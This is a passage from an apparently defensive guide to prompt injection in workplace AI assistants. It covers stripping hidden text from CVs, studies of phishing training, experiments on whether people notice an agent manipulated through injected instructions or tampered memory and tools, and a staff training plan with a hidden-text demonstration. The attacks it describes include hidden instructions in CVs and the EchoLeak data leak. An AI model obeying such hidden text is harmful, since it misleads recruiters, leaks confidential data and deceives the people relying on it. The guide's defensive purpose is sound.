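For the second step, the IT department sets up software that turns each CV into page images, reads the words from those images, and compares them with the text in the original file. Lin recommends this comparison to journals, and researchers have built tools for finding hidden prompts, such as *PhantomLint* (2025). The assistant gets only the words from the images, which removes most hidden text, including instructions hidden with an altered font.

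Small differences are often misread letters, which the recruiter can ignore. Going by Zhang and colleagues' rates, about four CVs would have suspicious passages, and in about two of those CVs the passages would be deliberate. The other passages might be decoration or scraps of a watermark left by a file converter.

The assistant must support every point with a quotation from the CV, and a criterion with no quotation gets no points. The recruiter adds up the points in a spreadsheet and doesn't ask the assistant whom to interview. A visible sentence praising the candidate as outstanding earns nothing, because it isn't evidence that the candidate has ordered supplies. The quotations also make the scores quick to check, though they can't show that a claim is true. An applicant who invents a job will still score well, and only an interview or a reference is likely to expose the invention.

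These rules also reduce influences other than hidden text. In Ye, Pang and colleagues' tests, AI reviewers favoured longer papers and famous authors. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports that authors can game AI review just by changing how they present their work.

A person then reads the 50 CVs that could plausibly lead to an interview and chooses the ten to interview. The random sample of ten rejected CVs is a rough check on the rejections. If one in five of the rejected CVs deserved a second look, the sample would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. On finding one, the recruiter would need to read more of the 150.

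The recruiter needs a rule for hidden text before any turns up, or a likeable candidate may be treated more leniently than an awkward one. A reasonable rule is to score everybody on the visible text alone and have a person look at every flagged passage. If a passage is an instruction to the AI, or lists a qualification missing from the visible text, the recruiter asks the applicant about it before deciding whether to exclude them. Some applicants will have used a template or paid someone to write the CV, and may not know what is in the file. The job advert should state the rule, which may deter some people from hiding text.

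Reading all 200 CVs at six minutes each would take 20 hours, so the procedure saves a little under six hours. It would save over ten if the IT department could automate the scoring, with a separate conversation for each CV. With only 40 applications, the recruiter could read every CV in four hours, and the assistant would probably save no time.

The same steps work for bids and for large piles of student work. A lawyer has to read an opponent's filing in full anyway, so the assistant's summary is only an aid. Reviewers of research papers should check the rules on using AI before they begin. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% banned AI from peer review and 91% prohibited uploading manuscripts to AI systems.

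## Training staff and measuring whether it works

The recruiter with 200 applications can follow a safe procedure only if someone has taught it to them. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* describes a poll of 6,500 people in seven countries, in which 58% of those who used AI had received no training on its security or privacy risks.

Employers have long used annual security courses against phishing, and the results suggest that adding prompt injection to these courses would achieve very little.

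### What phishing training achieves

The best evidence comes from UC San Diego Health, a healthcare organisation in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing there, covering 19,789 employees. Each employee got one fake phishing email a month, and clicking its link counted as a failure.

The organisation divided its staff at random into five groups. People in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page with either advice to read or questions to work through. For two of those groups, the page discussed the email they had just fallen for.

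Training lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, so in an organisation of 1,000 people, about 17 fewer would click on each email. The wording of the email mattered far more. A message about the recipient's Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

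The annual security course made no visible difference. People who had taken it in the past month failed about as often as people who were overdue for it.

The results were poor partly because few people read the training pages. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who didn't. They may have been more careful to begin with. However, employees who finished the pages of written advice did no better afterwards, which suggests that the exercise itself helped.

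Other studies have had more favourable results. Ho and colleagues cite one by Siadati and others, who examined eight months of exercises at an organisation with 19,000 employees and concluded that training helped people spot persuasive phishing emails. But the study had no randomly chosen control group, and the emails vary so much in how tempting they are that it is hard to be sure the training caused the improvement.

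*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) also found a benefit, but traced it to the regular reminder that phishing exists. Employees rarely read the training content. In Lain's earlier study of 14,000 employees, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an optional training page didn't help and may have done harm. In the group with training, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without it.

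Employers should expect a small benefit from awareness training, much of it from reminding staff of the risk. Training for a few minutes every couple of months is probably a better use of time than training for an hour once a year.

### What carries over to prompt injection

A phishing victim has to do something, such as click a link or type a password, and training can prepare people for that moment. Practice at spotting bad emails would not have helped against EchoLeak, because the employee never had to open one.

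People also approach an assistant differently from an email. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues point out that an unexpected email invites suspicion, whereas someone who has given an agent a job mainly wants to know whether it is done.

Some attacks end by asking a person to act, as with ChatGPhish's false login notice or the new bank details in Ines's inbox. The habits people learn from phishing training apply directly to these attacks, but the training will probably help only modestly, as it does with phishing.

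Training may help more with decisions people make before any attack, such as whether to connect a mailbox to an AI tool. The phishing studies didn't measure these choices, so this is a guess. But a user can make such a choice once, with time to think, and it still protects them when they are busy and have forgotten the training.

### Whether people notice a manipulated assistant

Few researchers have tested this directly. Li, Dai and colleagues describe their study as the first large study of people deceived by an attacker through an agent. They gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, with an agent set up to mislead them. Each person did three of nine tasks. Five tasks used indirect prompt injection, and the rest tampered with the agent's memory or tools.

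Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---:|
| One general notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the user at a suspicious answer | 25.0% |

Far fewer people could say what had gone wrong (2.7% of those with the notice and 17.2% of those with the alert). The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the exact differences between the warnings are uncertain, but all the rates are low. Even the 25% may be higher than a real product would achieve, because a real product can show an alert only when it has detected something suspicious.

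The alert helped most where checking was easy. In a web search task, it raised the share of people who noticed from 9.8% to 50%. In an email task, where they would have had to examine the messages closely, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

Confidence did not predict performance. People who felt sure they could spot problems with AI noticed 8.0% of the attacks, and less confident people noticed 8.9%. Among people who saw only the general notice, technical specialists noticed slightly fewer attacks than everyone else (6.8% against 9.6%). That gap could easily be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to exempt IT staff from the training.

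*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks. No attacker was involved, but some of the agent's work contained hidden defects. Participants who missed them were often highly confident. Some ran checks too general to reveal the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. "Always check the answer" is therefore poor advice by itself. A finance clerk needs to know which check to make, such as phoning the number in the contract.

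### Who should carry the burden

These results support the view that security is a job for providers and IT departments. Users can't see most injected instructions, rarely notice the effects, and had no setting that would have stopped EchoLeak. The Decoder complained that talk of scams shifts responsibility onto users, and the same applies to training. Ho and colleagues similarly conclude that an organisation with limited money will probably get more protection against phishing from technical measures, such as password managers.

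But providers can't make every choice for staff, who may use AI assistants that their IT department doesn't know about and so can't configure. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports an IBM-sponsored survey in which 80% of American office workers used AI in their jobs and only 22% relied entirely on tools from their employer.

Staff also decide which programs to connect to an AI assistant. Grosse and Ebert surveyed regular UK users of AI assistants in mid-2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). Of the 601 who used an assistant at work, 39% had given it material that someone else had created, 24% had connected it to another program, and 12% had done both. Connectors have become more common since then. Whether the employer allowed assistants was the only significant predictor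 of connecting programs at work, so the employer's policy appears to matter more than employees' technical skill or concern about security.

Staff also approve agents' actions and report problems. Holding them accountable for these choices is fair, as long as nobody blames them for missing text they couldn't see.

| Who | Should do | Should not have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Use the approved tool, connect only what the task needs, check facts before acting on them, read approval requests, report early | Find hidden text, or decide whether something odd was an attack |
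| Managers | Decide which tasks an agent may do, allow time for checking, accept false alarms without blame | Configure the product |
| IT and security | Offer a tool that people want to use, set safe defaults, know what each assistant can reach, strip hidden text, answer reports quickly | Decide alone how much risk a business task is worth |
| Provider | Make the model resist attacks, close routes for data leaks, write approval requests that people can understand, fix and disclose flaws | Know which of a customer's documents are confidential |

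CIS, a US non-profit that publishes security standards, recommends six actions to organisations that use generative AI. Only one is staff training. The others include keeping an inventory of what AI tools can access, and covering AI in penetration tests, in which testers attack the organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

Before adding an instruction to staff training, a manager should ask whether IT could make it unnecessary by changing a setting. For example, if the AI tool is disconnected from the shared drive by default, the organisation doesn't have to teach 400 people to disconnect it.

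### A 30-minute session

Training should teach staff above all that any text an AI assistant reads may steer it, so they should decide what the assistant can access before it reads anything. Staff who remember only this can still work out why it is risky to let an assistant read a stranger's PDF while it is connected to a mailbox.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | The trainer explains the idea with the example of the recruiter and the CV |
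| 3–10 | The trainer gives the demonstration |
| 10–18 | The trainer introduces three habits, and everyone opens their own settings and disconnects something they don't use |
| 18–27 | Pairs work through an exercise from their own job |
| 27–30 | Everyone saves the security team's phone number and hears what happens after a report |

The three habits are to cut the assistant's access before it reads outside material, to open the original before acting on an answer, and to stop and report anything odd without waiting to be sure. The first deserves the most time because it limits the damage even when nobody notices the attack. Staff should change their settings during the training session, since many won't do it afterwards.

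#### The demonstration

Howard's quiz with a hidden sixth problem is a good model. The trainer makes a one-page PDF that lists five things to buy for an office party and adds a sixth, "purple teapot", in white text. The group counts the items on the screen, and then the trainer asks the assistant to list them. If the answer includes a purple teapot, everybody can see that the assistant has read something they couldn't. Selecting all the text on the page shows where the hidden item was.

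The teapot is only an item on a list, so nobody has to write an attack or get a model to disobey its training. The trainer should explain that an attacker would put an instruction in the same place, but that the demonstration shows only how hidden text reaches the assistant, not whether the assistant would obey a hidden command.

The trainer should use the approved assistant in a new conversation, with connectors and memory off, and tell the security team beforehand. The trainer should also keep the test file off the shared drive, because a colleague's assistant may find it months later and follow the injected instruction while handling a real order.

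Some products will discard the white text or point it out, so the trainer should test the file on the morning of the session and keep a screenshot of an earlier run in which the injection worked. If the assistant does warn about the hidden text, the trainer should show the group that too and remind them that it may miss the next one.

#### Exercises for four groups

| Group | Situation | Good response |
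|---|---|---|
| HR | The assistant puts one candidate far ahead but quotes nothing from the CV | Open the CV, look for the evidence, and ask IT to compare the file's text with the visible page |
| Legal | A summary finds no weaknesses in the other side's filing, and the same conversation contains confidential advice to the client | Read the filing, and use a separate conversation for anything the other side wrote |
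| Finance | An inbox summary includes an urgent change to a supplier's bank details | Ignore the link, phone the number in the contract, and report it |
| Executive assistants | An agent that is booking a trip asks to share the chief executive's whole diary with a conference organiser | Refuse, stop the task, and report it |

Executive assistants need a few extra minutes of training because they often work in someone else's mailbox. If they approve a connector, they may expose the chief executive's email as well as their own, and strangers often write to chief executives. The executive and their assistant should agree in advance on what the AI tool may access.

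Each group should also get an innocent case, such as a candidate who really is far better than the others or a supplier that really has changed banks. Without these, people can get every exercise right by refusing everything, which they can't do at work.

Li, Dai and colleagues argue for this kind of practice, which they compare to a flight simulator. Among people who noticed an attack after a reminder or an alert, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future. That is encouraging, but the researchers didn't bring them back later to see whether they caught more attacks.

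### What to measure

Most courses end with a quiz, because quizzes are cheap and produce a score. In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) randomly assigned 151 people to a three-minute lesson either on AI risks or on passwords, backups and software updates. On an 18-question test straight afterwards, the group taught about AI risks scored higher, averaging 65.3% compared with 57.4%.

A gain of nearly eight points from a three-minute lesson is impressive, and the random assignment makes it likely that the lesson caused it. But the test covered material that only one group had just studied, and Aydin marked some answers by how well they applied the lesson's principles. The result shows that people can learn the material quickly, but not what they would do at work a month later.

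Ho and colleagues review studies in which people's scores on security quizzes fell back to where they started within four or five months. In one study, the gain was gone after a month. People taking a quiz also know that the subject is security, while at work they are thinking about other things, such as late deliveries. The annual course in San Diego included quizzes but had no visible effect on who clicked.

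**Reports** are a better measure. The security team can count them and note how quickly the first one arrives after an attack or an exercise. Speed matters. Ines's early phone call, for example, led the team to 14 other mailboxes. A rise in reports after training is usually good news, even if most are false alarms. A low number is hard to interpret because it may mean nothing happened or nobody noticed.

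**Connectors removed** are easy to count if the product gives administrators a list. IT can compare the number of active connectors just before the session, a week later and three months later, without relying on anyone's memory. The target shouldn't be zero active connectors, because it's worse if someone disconnects their mailbox and then pastes the same emails into a personal AI assistant. IT should also watch for a rise in unapproved tools.

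The most informative measure is **what people choose in a realistic exercise**. Staff do a short task in a practice copy of the assistant, using answers and approval requests the trainer has written in advance. The trainer records who opened the original, who refused an unnecessary request and who reported it. This way, everyone faces the same situation and nobody has to put injected instructions into real mailboxes. Staff should know that exercises will happen and that the results won't affect their jobs, as UC San Diego Health assured its employees.

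#### A fair comparison

Suppose a hospital group has 400 office staff. It randomly picks 200 to train in March, trains the other 200 in June, and gives everyone the same exercise in May. Any difference between the two halves' results beyond chance should then be due to the training. If the hospital group instead trained everyone in March and compared results from exercises in February and May, a harder exercise in May could make good training look useless.

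With 200 people in each half, the comparison can reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,100 people per group to detect a difference of five points, so Ines's hospital group is too small to detect an effect as small as the one in San Diego. The comparison is still worth making. If 50% of the trained staff open the original and only 25% of the others do, the session is probably worth repeating. If the figures are 33% and 30%, the session had no large effect, and the hospital group should spend the next month on better default settings.

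### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act used to require providers of AI systems and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work) to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a softer duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS (2026).

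The duty covers staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI systems on the organisation's behalf. The organisation must take into account what these people already know, the context in which they will use the system, and the people it will be used on. It doesn't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers softened the article partly because the old duty was a burden on smaller companies.

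Article 4 doesn't mention prompt injection or prescribe a course, a test or a certificate. A session like the one above could count as one measure, and adapting it for HR or finance fits the requirement to consider context. The session alone is unlikely to be enough, because AI literacy also includes things like ordinary mistakes and bias. The European Union has told the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

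Before the legal duty was softened, European Commission guidance warned that asking staff to read an AI system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". That warning still seems to hold in practice, since people in San Diego barely read their training pages.
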